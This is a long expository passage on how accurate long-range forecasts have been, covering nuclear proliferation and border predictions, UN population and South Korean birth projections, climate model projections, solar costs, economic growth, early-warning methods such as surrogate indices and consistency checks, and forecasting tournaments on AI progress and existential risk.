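Over all three horizons, the nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. On borders, the specialists did slightly worse than the generalists, 0.097 against 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups beat the base rate on borders, but only narrowly at 25 years.

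The nuclear specialists' advantage came almost entirely from resolution, meaning that they were better at telling the future nuclear powers from the rest. Both groups were well calibrated. At 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. The specialists were also wrong less often when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear (23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists).

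In notes from 1997, one participant reasoned that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The participant thought India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The participant was unsure about the Middle East, where several countries had the means but Israel and the United States were watching them.

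### How fast accuracy fell

Errors grew with the horizon on both topics, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. That ratio is rough because it comes from yearly increases in the Brier score of 0.005 and 0.002, which the researchers had already rounded. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7.

Part of this growth in error is not due to a loss of skill, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and rare events are easier to score well on than fairly common ones. The base-rate rule's error therefore rises too, from 0.09 to 0.17 for borders. A better measure of skill is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't. This chance is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking.

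Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues calculate this measure for each horizon in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to three commentaries on the study. The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' score fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy dropped from 0.86 to 0.75. The nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts therefore ranked the countries almost as well as their five-year forecasts, and even the 25-year border forecasts were well above chance.

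Averaging many people's forecasts also helped, most of all at 25 years. A more elaborate method, which tries to combine the separate information each person holds, worked best at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge had lost some of its value by then, so forecasts differed mostly because of random errors, which averaging cancels out. For questions about borders, the generalists' average was slightly better than the specialists'. A planner with a 25-year question of that kind may gain more from asking several informed people than from finding the leading authority.

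### How much weight the nuclear result can bear

Only three countries went nuclear, so the specialists' success depends on a handful of events. Only one, Pakistan's test after the 1997 survey, fell within the five-year forecast period. Tetlock and colleagues note that a decision-maker who acted whenever a specialist gave a five-year chance of 30% or more would have caught 82% of the cases, with false alarms in only 4% of the others. The 82% means that nine of the eleven specialists in 1997 gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance.

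The statistical test of the specialists' lead also overstates the amount of evidence. It counts 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as separate questions, but most of the countries appear in both surveys and all appear at three horizons, so the answers are related. For example, a person who foresaw North Korea's bomb within ten years would also have foreseen it within 25.

Participants gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to round anything nearer to 0% than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Rounding 4% down to zero barely changes a Brier score, but it hides any difference between someone who thought a country was almost certain to stay non-nuclear and someone who saw a small but real danger. Participants also spent only about a minute on each country, and Tetlock and colleagues think more time might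 have improved their accuracy.

Sceptics object that the questions were easy and the period calm. The researchers did choose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. But the specialists kept their lead when the researchers looked only at the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, and also when they added countries that had seemed close to doing so, such as Iran. The lead therefore did not depend on including countries that were easy to predict, though it may still have depended on the choice of slow-moving subjects. No one would expect similar results for a question such as who will be American president in 25 years.

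The specialists' advantage could also depend on how history happened to turn out. Participants in both groups had thought it roughly as likely as not that Iran would get nuclear weapons within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had done so in 2008, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they rescored them as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also got nuclear weapons, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. In their later reply, they were more pessimistic and expected that the advantage would have disappeared quickly if an Iranian bomb had led one country after another to get nuclear weapons, across the Arab world and beyond.

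In 1997, specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. A single attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, and the specialists' average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the 0.73 for everyone else. The absence of an attack doesn't prove that 5% was nearer the true risk than 13%.

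Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a different measure for rare disasters, the logarithmic score, which is −ln *p* when a forecaster has given probability *p* to what then happened. If a war breaks out after one forecaster gave it 5% and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 4.6. A forecaster who gave a catastrophe zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

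The researchers also projected the errors beyond 25 years with the curve

error after *t* years = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*α*)^−*β*).

The error starts at zero and reaches 0.5 after *α* years, and *β* sets the shape of the rise. On this projection, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% to everything soon after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a century. But the curve is based on only three horizons, and always answering 50% is a very weak benchmark when events are rare. Always answering 0% had an error of only 0.12 on nuclear weapons at 25 years, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The projection therefore gives little reason to trust anyone's forecasts for 2076.

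### Why expertise helped on only one topic

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast points out that building a nuclear bomb is technically difficult, so even someone who follows the news closely will misread a country's progress and is likely to underestimate the work involved. Border disputes are more common and take less technical knowledge to understand. Poast is encouraged that forecasters classified more than 90% of cases correctly. That figure overstates their skill, because always answering "no" would have been right in about 92% of the nuclear cases and 85% of the border cases. The specialists were right in 96% and 90%, respectively.

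Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, offers a more general explanation, which Tetlock and colleagues adopt in their reply. Expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular enough for someone to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for too many reasons, and few people can know the politics of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus equally well. Treisman adds that a distant forecast can be easier than a near one. In his own research, he found that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict over a long period than a short one.

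Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suspects that the generalists were relying on a single theory. Many scholars of the time believed that each state will eventually want its own bomb because no authority protects states from each other. On that theory, countries such as Japan, Taiwan and Egypt were serious risks. The generalists did give most of these countries higher chances than the specialists did, with 10% versus 5% for Japan and 7% versus 1% for Taiwan.

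But the generalists also gave higher chances than the specialists to the countries that the theory did not single out, an average of 8% against 4%. Under the theory, Pakistan should have been the most worrying case, because it had a powerful and hostile neighbour with a bomb programme. Yet the generalists gave it only 51%, while the specialists gave it 71%. The generalists may simply have known less and kept their answers closer to the middle.

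Poast also questions whether yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to test, since a good theory predicts what will happen under given conditions. His example is the international relations scholar John Mearsheimer, who argued in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war. Mearsheimer had assumed, in a footnote, that the NATO alliance would dissolve. It expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. That conclusion is too generous, because Mearsheimer's forecast of what would follow NATO's end has not been tested, so planners can't count it as a success.

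Tetlock and colleagues accept that a government told that Iran has a 30% chance of going nuclear would find it much more useful to know how far sanctions or threats would change that chance. But each added condition leaves fewer forecasts that anyone can score. Even John Maynard Keynes, who famously and correctly warned in 1919 that the peace treaty with Germany would lead to disaster, identified only the broad danger. Nobody at the time could have foreseen that the disaster would come through the rise of the Nazi party and the later policy of appeasement.

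Tetlock and colleagues propose a forecasting tournament from 2024 to 2049 that could test Treisman's explanation. Some non-specialists would get a short checklist, with questions such as whether a country has the means to build a bomb and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. If nuclear forecasts were easier because nuclear proliferation has regular causes, the checklist should bring these non-specialists closer to the specialists' accuracy, and a similar checklist for borders should help less. The researchers admit that choosing questions that will be neither too easy nor too hard over those 25 years itself requires a long-range forecast.

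## Which quantities have been predictable over decades

Official projections avoid several of the problems with old forecasts, because demographers, climate scientists and economists publish dated numbers and statistical agencies keep measuring the same quantities for other reasons. How many years ahead a projection is made has been a poor guide to its accuracy. United Nations (UN) demographers' 1958 projection of the world's population in 2000 was 3.6% too high, but when South Korea's statistics office, working from 2010, projected the number of births in 2022, its figure was 83% too high.

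### Population

UN projections of the world's population in 2000, made from 1958 onward, were off by an average of 2.8%, according to *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the US National Research Council's review. The 1958 projection was 6.28 billion, compared with the UN's 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion. Only the 1968 projection missed by more than 4%. All the projections were too high, mainly because fertility fell faster than demographers expected in several countries. Keilman (1998) describes earlier research that traced a similar overestimate for developing countries largely to the rapid slowdown in China's population growth.

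Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) reports similar accuracy, with most UN projections since 1968 within 1 to 2% of the world total and none off by more than 5%. The National Research Council, however, had put the 1968 projection for 2000 at 7% too high. Part of the disagreement may arise because demographers keep revising their estimates of past populations. Between 1951 and 1996, the UN changed its published estimate of the world's population in 1950 seventeen times. Projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10%, so the accuracy of the 1958 projection may be partly luck.

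Projections for single countries were much less accurate. Their average error grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every additional five years, from 4.8% at five years to 17% at thirty. Some of this error came from the starting figures, because demographers' estimates of the current population were off by about 3% on average. In Nigeria, the 1991 census led them to cut their estimates by almost 30%.

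Population projections are more accurate for the world than for individual countries, partly because overestimates for some countries offset underestimates for others. The world total also doesn't depend on migration, which is very hard to project. Demographers correctly projected the direction of a country's net migration only 60% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. Demographers also take more care over the largest countries, which hold most of the world's people. For projections twenty years ahead, the average error was 4% for countries of 100 million or more and 19% for those under one million.

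Population projections start with this year's population, add births and arrivals, and subtract deaths and departures. The calculation is so simple that nearly all the error comes from the starting count or from the rates that demographers assume. For example, demographers expected life expectancy in the Soviet Union and its successor states to rise, but it stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years from 1970 to the late 1990s. In sub-Saharan Africa, where HIV/AIDS spread and economies grew slowly, their twenty-year projections of life expectancy were almost five years too high.

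Wrong rates cause little error in forecasts about people who are already alive. For large regions, 15-year projections of the number of people aged 15 to 64 were within about 2% of the actual number. Projections over 25 years were accurate only for ages 25 to 64. In both cases, the accurate age range includes only people born before the projection was made. Errors were larger for the youngest and oldest people. Fifteen-year projections for Europe and North America had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people over eighty.

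The same split appears within a single South Korean projection. The table compares the statistics office's main projection from 2010 with the result twelve years later, using figures from Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries*.

| South Korea in 2022 | Projected from 2010 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| Births | 450,000 | 246,000 |
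| Share of people aged 65 and over | 17.2% | 17.4% |

Everyone aged 65 or over in 2022 was already at least 52 in 2010, but births depended on decisions that couples had yet to make. The office also published a pessimistic projection of 320,000 births, which was still 30% too high. When it revised the projections from a 2015 base, it raised the pessimistic figure to 351,000, further from the actual number.

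Demographers may be repeating the mistake. South Korean fertility is now 0.75 children per woman. The UN assumes it will recover to 1 by mid-century and 1.3 by 2100, as Our World in Data's *South Korea's population is set to shrink* (2026) reports. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, found no rebound in the number of children women had over their lifetimes in places where that number had fallen low. Annual birth rates can recover for a while without changing the lifetime number if government incentives lead couples to have the same number of children sooner.

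### Global temperature

Climate projections also combine a model with assumptions. The model calculates how much the Earth warms when greenhouse gases and other influences change its energy balance. The assumptions set the future course of those influences, which scientists call forcing and measure in watts per square metre. Forcing depends mostly on how much people emit, which a climate model does not predict.

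*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compares 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures. Each comparison runs from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended, and covers 16 to 40 years. The paper counts a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between the two includes zero.

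Ten of the 17 projections passed on warming over time. Hausfather and colleagues then set aside errors in the input by comparing the warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing).

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, so the result is in degrees of warming per doubling. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed, including five that had failed before. One projection that had passed before now failed.

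The best-known case is a projection that James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published in 1988. They gave three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than in reality, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives a rough estimate that the model also warmed about 21% too much for a given forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

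The correction made some good projections look worse. The table gives skill scores, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than assuming temperature would not change.

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
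| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C (drastic cuts) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| First report of the UN's climate panel, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Manabe and Mitchell got the warming nearly right because two errors cancelled. They assumed that the air warms at once, without the delay from heating the oceans, so their models responded too strongly. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was somewhat low. Anyone who judged their models only by the temperature in 2000 would have trusted them too much.

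The average score did not improve, so the rise from 10 passes to 14 is weaker evidence for the models than it looks. Uncertainty about past forcing weakens it further by widening the range of observations a projection can match. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, argue that cooling from aerosols (fine particles in the air) was still growing between 1970 and 2005. If so, total forcing rose less than most estimates indicate. The observed warming would then imply that the climate responds more strongly to forcing, and some models that passed might not be sensitive enough.

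Scenario B has looked better since 2017. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists updated in January 2026, gives observed warming of 0.23°C per decade since 1984, against 0.29°C in Scenario B, an overestimate of about 26%. This trend starts four years earlier than the one in the other comparison, and recent years have been unusually hot, so the improvement depends partly on which years are counted.

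Newer models have not been clearly more accurate. Hausfather compared three later generations with observations in a December 2025 article, which Skeptical Science republished as *Comparing climate models with observations*. On average, models from about 2004 matched the warming since 1970, while those from about 2020 warmed roughly a quarter too fast because some of them responded too strongly to carbon dioxide. But modellers built both generations after most of that period had passed. In the years since they were built, the 2004 models have warmed too slowly, and observed trends since about 2003 lie above the range that covers 90% of their runs. Hausfather expects that natural swings explain part of the recent rise, and thinks it is too early to say how much of it will last.

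A city that built sea defences for Scenario B would have paid for the whole 54% error, whichever part of the forecast caused it. But the cause affects what the city does next. If the model's response is sound, scientists can rerun it with better emissions figures and keep using it, whereas if the response is wrong, better figures may even make the forecast worse, as they would have for Manabe and Mitchell.

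### Energy demand and solar power

Energy forecasters had more trouble predicting how people would respond to prices. In 2002, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey reviewed old forecasts of American energy use and found that actual use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the forecast range. The forecasters had not foreseen how far the economy could adapt to the oil shocks of the 1970s by using energy more efficiently. Someone who had known the future price of oil could still have underestimated this response.

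Forecasters underestimated how quickly the cost of solar power would fall. Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022) gathered 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020, all from large models of energy and the economy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, these average and actual rates leave 77% and 20% of the original cost, so the average projection ended at almost four times the true cost.

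Way and colleagues found that extending past trends worked much better. Modellers had assumed minimum costs that solar power soon fell below, and limits on how fast it could spread. These errors reinforce each other. A model that keeps solar power expensive will show people buying little of it, and manufacturers who sell little have fewer chances to cut costs. The International Energy Agency's main scenarios had a similar bias. For years they showed new installations levelling off while actual installations kept rising. The agency says its scenarios show where given policies would lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of the method, but utilities and governments still needed to know how much solar power to expect.

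Trends also succeeded in Farmer and Lafond's larger test, though with wide errors. The choice of solar power as the example here favours trends, because its costs kept falling, unlike those of nuclear power.

### Economic growth

Economists can seldom separate response from input so cleanly, and the best long-range test of economic forecasts uses models that don't represent causes. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) studied ten quantities, including growth in income per person, inflation and interest rates, from up to 18 countries. They had 136 series, most of them about 150 years long. Starting with the first 48 years of each series, they forecast its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and did the same again.

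They had each model give a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time, then counted how often it did. For quantities that tend to return to an average, such as growth and inflation, a simple model in which today's departure from the average gradually fades did well. A random walk suited quantities that can wander for decades, such as interest rates and exchange rates. The table shows the share of outcomes inside the range for the median series, with the spread across the middle half of the series in brackets.

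| Years ahead | Quantities that return to an average | Quantities that wander |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West conclude that economists can make reasonably calibrated forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but not 50. The medians at 25 years are close to 68%, but results for individual series vary widely, especially for quantities that don't tend to return to a stable average.

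Choosing the wrong model made the 25-year range too wide or too narrow. When Lunsford and West applied the random walk to quantities that return to an average, its range contained the outcome 98% of the time, because it was about 14 times as wide as the range from the simplest model. In the simplest model, each year is an independent draw around the past average. For quantities that wander, that model's range contained the 25-year outcome only 9% of the time. A forecaster in 1919 would have had only 48 years of data to decide which kind each quantity was.

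The test also provides less independent evidence than its 136 series suggest. A 25-year forecast made in 1950 shares 24 of its years with one made in 1951, and each series has at most four non-overlapping 25-year periods, or two 50-year periods. Countries also went through the same depression and world war, so the poor results at 50 years could reflect those few upheavals as much as any general limit on forecasting.

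A well-calibrated forecast can still be imprecise. If average yearly growth differs from the forecast by one percentage point, income per person will be about 28% off after 25 years. A pension fund could use the forecast range to decide how much to hold in reserve, but the range is too wide to predict how rich its members will be.

### What the predictable quantities share

The quantities with good forecast records mostly change slowly, because yearly additions and losses are small compared with the existing stock. Physical or accounting constraints also limit the values they can take. Many are sums or averages of separate parts, so errors in the parts tend to cancel out.

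| Quantity | Record | Slow stock | Physical or accounting limit | Many independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Average error of 2.8% for 2000 | Yes | Yes, with no migration | Mostly |
| People aged 25 to 64 in large regions | Within about 2% at 25 years | Yes, all already alive | Yes | Mostly |
| Global temperature | 10 of 17 projections consistent | Yes, heat in the oceans | Yes, the Earth's energy balance | Yes, local weather |
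| Average economic growth | Calibrated ranges at 25 years, but wide | No | No | Partly, good and bad years |
| A country's net migration | Direction right 60% of the time | No | Few | No, one war can move millions |
| Cost of solar power | Average model almost four times too high at 10 years | No | None that was close | No |

By this rule, forecasters should have predicted South Korean births well. Almost every woman who could give birth in 2022 was already alive in 2010, and the number of such women changes slowly. Biology limits how many children each can have. The total is also the sum of decisions by millions of separate couples.

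If those couples had decided independently, with the chances that the statistics office assumed, the random variation in 450,000 births would have been about 670, the square root of the total. The forecast was actually off by 204,000, about 300 times as much. The couples' decisions were not independent because they faced the same housing costs, working hours and changing ideas about family life. The number of parts in a total is therefore a poor guide to how predictable it is unless we also consider what could change them all at once.

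The same weakness could spoil the UN's good record on world population, which relied on errors in different countries cancelling out. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick fitted a model of fertility to 236 countries and found that 219 had their own downward trend, with none levelling off. If fertility keeps falling faster than demographers expect in most countries, the errors will add up rather than cancel. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gave an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier, and projected the peak for the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put it in 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

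## Learning that a forecast is wrong before its date

The UN and its critics disagree by about thirty years on when world population will peak. They also forecast different birth rates before then, and statisticians count births every year, so people can learn which side is closer before the peak. Feedback delay, the time between making a forecast and getting evidence good enough to correct it, can be much shorter than the forecast horizon.

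The simplest way to find out sooner that a long-range forecast is wrong is to add intermediate forecasts. Someone who predicts the sea level in 2076 can also predict it for 2031 and 2036. However, the early figures may be too noisy to separate a good forecast from a bad one, and a forecast can be right for ten years and then fail because the system starts to behave differently.

### Telling 4 millimetres a year from 8

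Suppose a coastal city has planned for the sea to rise by 4 mm a year, but the true rate could be 8. Over fifty years that is the difference between 20 cm and 40 cm. Each year's reading also departs from the trend by a random amount with a standard deviation of 30 mm, independent of other years. If an engineer fits a straight line to *n* yearly readings, the standard error of the measured trend is about

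30 × √(12/*n*³) mm a year.

The error falls quickly with time because each extra year adds a reading and lengthens the line. The table shows the chance that the engineer picks the wrong rate by choosing the one nearer the measured trend. The last two columns show how strongly a Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory, would believe the rate is 8 mm if the measured trend were exactly 8.

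| Years of readings | Standard error (mm a year) | Chance of picking the wrong rate | Belief in 8 mm, starting from 10% | Belief in 8 mm, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.3 | 41% | 11% | 52% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 27% | 19% | 68% |
| 15 | 1.8 | 13% | 58% | 92% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 4% | 98% | 99.7% |

The Bayesian gets these beliefs by multiplying the odds on 8 mm by exp(4(*b* − 6)/*SE*²), where *b* is the measured trend and *SE* is its standard error. After 15 years with *b* = 8, the multiplier is about 12, so odds of 1 to 9 become 12 to 9.

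So after ten years of readings, someone who trusted the plan has barely changed their mind. A measured trend of 8 rules out 4 at the usual 95% level only after 14 years. Luck matters a great deal around that time. At 15 years, a measured trend one standard error too low would leave the sceptical Bayesian at 13%, and one standard error too high would take them to 93%.

Using better instruments to halve the noise would shorten the wait by only 37%. Noise that persists from year to year, like Perth's runs of dry years, makes the wait longer. If half of each year's departure carried over into the next, the engineer would need about 22 years of readings to learn as much as from 15 years of independent readings.

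After 15 to 20 years at the faster rate, the sea would be only 60 to 80 mm higher than forecast. Whether the city discovers the error in time depends on its lead time, the years it needs to raise its defences.

### Early outcomes that stand in for late ones

Researchers testing a cancer drug often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. A measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the long-run outcome.

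Their method uses two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment in which some people receive a treatment and others don't, and it includes only early outcomes. The second covers other people whose early and late outcomes are both known, though it need not record who was treated. The researchers use the second set to learn how to predict late outcomes from early ones, then predict the late outcome for everyone in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the average difference in predicted late outcomes between treated and untreated people.

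Athey and colleagues tried this on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients were in the programme and 1,040 were in the comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They set the later Riverside results aside and estimated the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people in three other places. With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefit faded.

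With only one quarter of data, however, the index gave 1.1 points. A planner who did not know the answer could not have known whether one quarter was enough or six were needed. The test was also easier than it looks, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched known long-run results, so that later users don't have to guess.

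The method requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogates. This requirement would fail if, for example, smaller school classes raised adult earnings through habits that test scores do not capture. Researchers cannot detect such a gap from the two data sets, and if there is one and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the true effect could take any value. In nine long-running trials in development economics, surrogate estimates were too low on average, probably in part because important surrogates were missing.

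Athey and colleagues also have to assume that early and late outcomes are linked in the same way in both sets of data. Fifty-year outcomes known today come from people or places first observed in about 1976. A planner who applies the link found in those outcomes to a plan for 2076 assumes that no regime change will alter it, which is one of the main things the planner would want to check.

### Checks that need no outcome

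A planner can check some forecasts against each other as soon as they are made. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that Boston's water demand will pass 300 million gallons a day by 2040, and a 20% chance that it will by 2050. At least one of these must be wrong, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten rules of this kind to language models. One rule requires today's forecast to equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose an engineer sees a 20% chance that sea-level readings will be high over the next decade, and would put the chance of flooding by 2076 at 70% if they are and 30% if they aren't. Today's forecast of flooding must then be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%. If the engineer says 50% instead, the mistake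 can be found without waiting until 2076.

The researchers measured each inconsistency by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the forecasts. They compared these measurements with the models' Brier scores on questions that resolved in mid-2024. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities.

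But when Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts until they fitted certain rules, the forecasts became no more consistent with other rules and no more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) has the more modest aim of imposing consistency without losing accuracy. Consistent forecasts can share a false assumption. Perth's engineers could have satisfied all ten rules while working from the rainfall of a climate that no longer existed. The correlation also comes from questions that closed within months. Paleka and colleagues have released 3,000 checks on questions that come due in 2028, allowing a somewhat longer test.

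Another approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. An organiser splits forecasters with good records into two teams and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If people expect the other team to research the question properly, their best strategy is to do the same and answer honestly.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested a version of this on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, participants forecast oil prices, the weather, Covid-19 cases and other figures for 30 June. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third was given prizes at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central forecasts, and both beat the third. When the researchers scored the full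 range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

Karger and colleagues recognise that this could fail in several ways. Everyone might settle on the same lazy answer, friends on opposite teams might collude, or someone with unusual information might leave it out of their forecast because the other team won't have it. Large teams reduce the last problem. If each of 50 people on a team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

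A larger team does not protect against an error that everyone shares, and the experiment could not test for such errors over decades. The superforecasters on the panel were the most accurate group over those few weeks, so matching them brought people closer to the truth. But nobody knows whether the panel is right on a question about 2076. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such methods would be worth having even if they improved planning only one to five years ahead.

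### How far people change their minds

In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They had four months and cash incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much. The experts remained more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run.

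After running the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute held an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a project in which people who disagree look for evidence that could settle their disagreement. Eleven participants were worried about AI and 11 were sceptical. They read, argued and held video calls over eight weeks, with the typical sceptic spending 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the project's arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

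Karger and colleagues suspect that participants in the original tournament looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no upcoming result could embarrass them. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

Stubbornness may explain the small changes, but they were reasonable if both groups were right that the next few years would reveal little about the danger. Participants in the later project searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their views about 2100, and they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a Bayesian would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. In the sea-level example, a measured trend of 8 mm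 a year would take about 19 years to provide evidence that strong.

Scientists who have worked with their opponents report more changes in belief. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures are self-reported, and such projects usually produce new data within a few years, but no one can collect data on 2100 that soon.

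### The first results on AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On the four about AI's performance in tests and competitions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Under reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the superforecasters' answer, the best forecast would have been about 2%.

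Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were usually less accurate than they would have been by simply assuming no change or extending the current trend.

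Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

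In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The survey's forecasts for other tests were mostly fairly close, though its forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. The forecasters Todd reviewed also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. The many misses he found are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than their number suggests, because most come from a single trend that ran faster than people expected.

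In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is close to what a Bayesian would do with weak evidence. By the end of 2025 he had settled on the faster trend, and he says his forecasts improved. He could correct them in months, rather than the decades needed in the sea-level example, because AI was improving very quickly compared with the noise in the measurements.

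In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about the risks by 2100. Selecting people by their short-run scores would therefore not settle the disagreement about those risks. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so short-run skill could still be useful over long periods.

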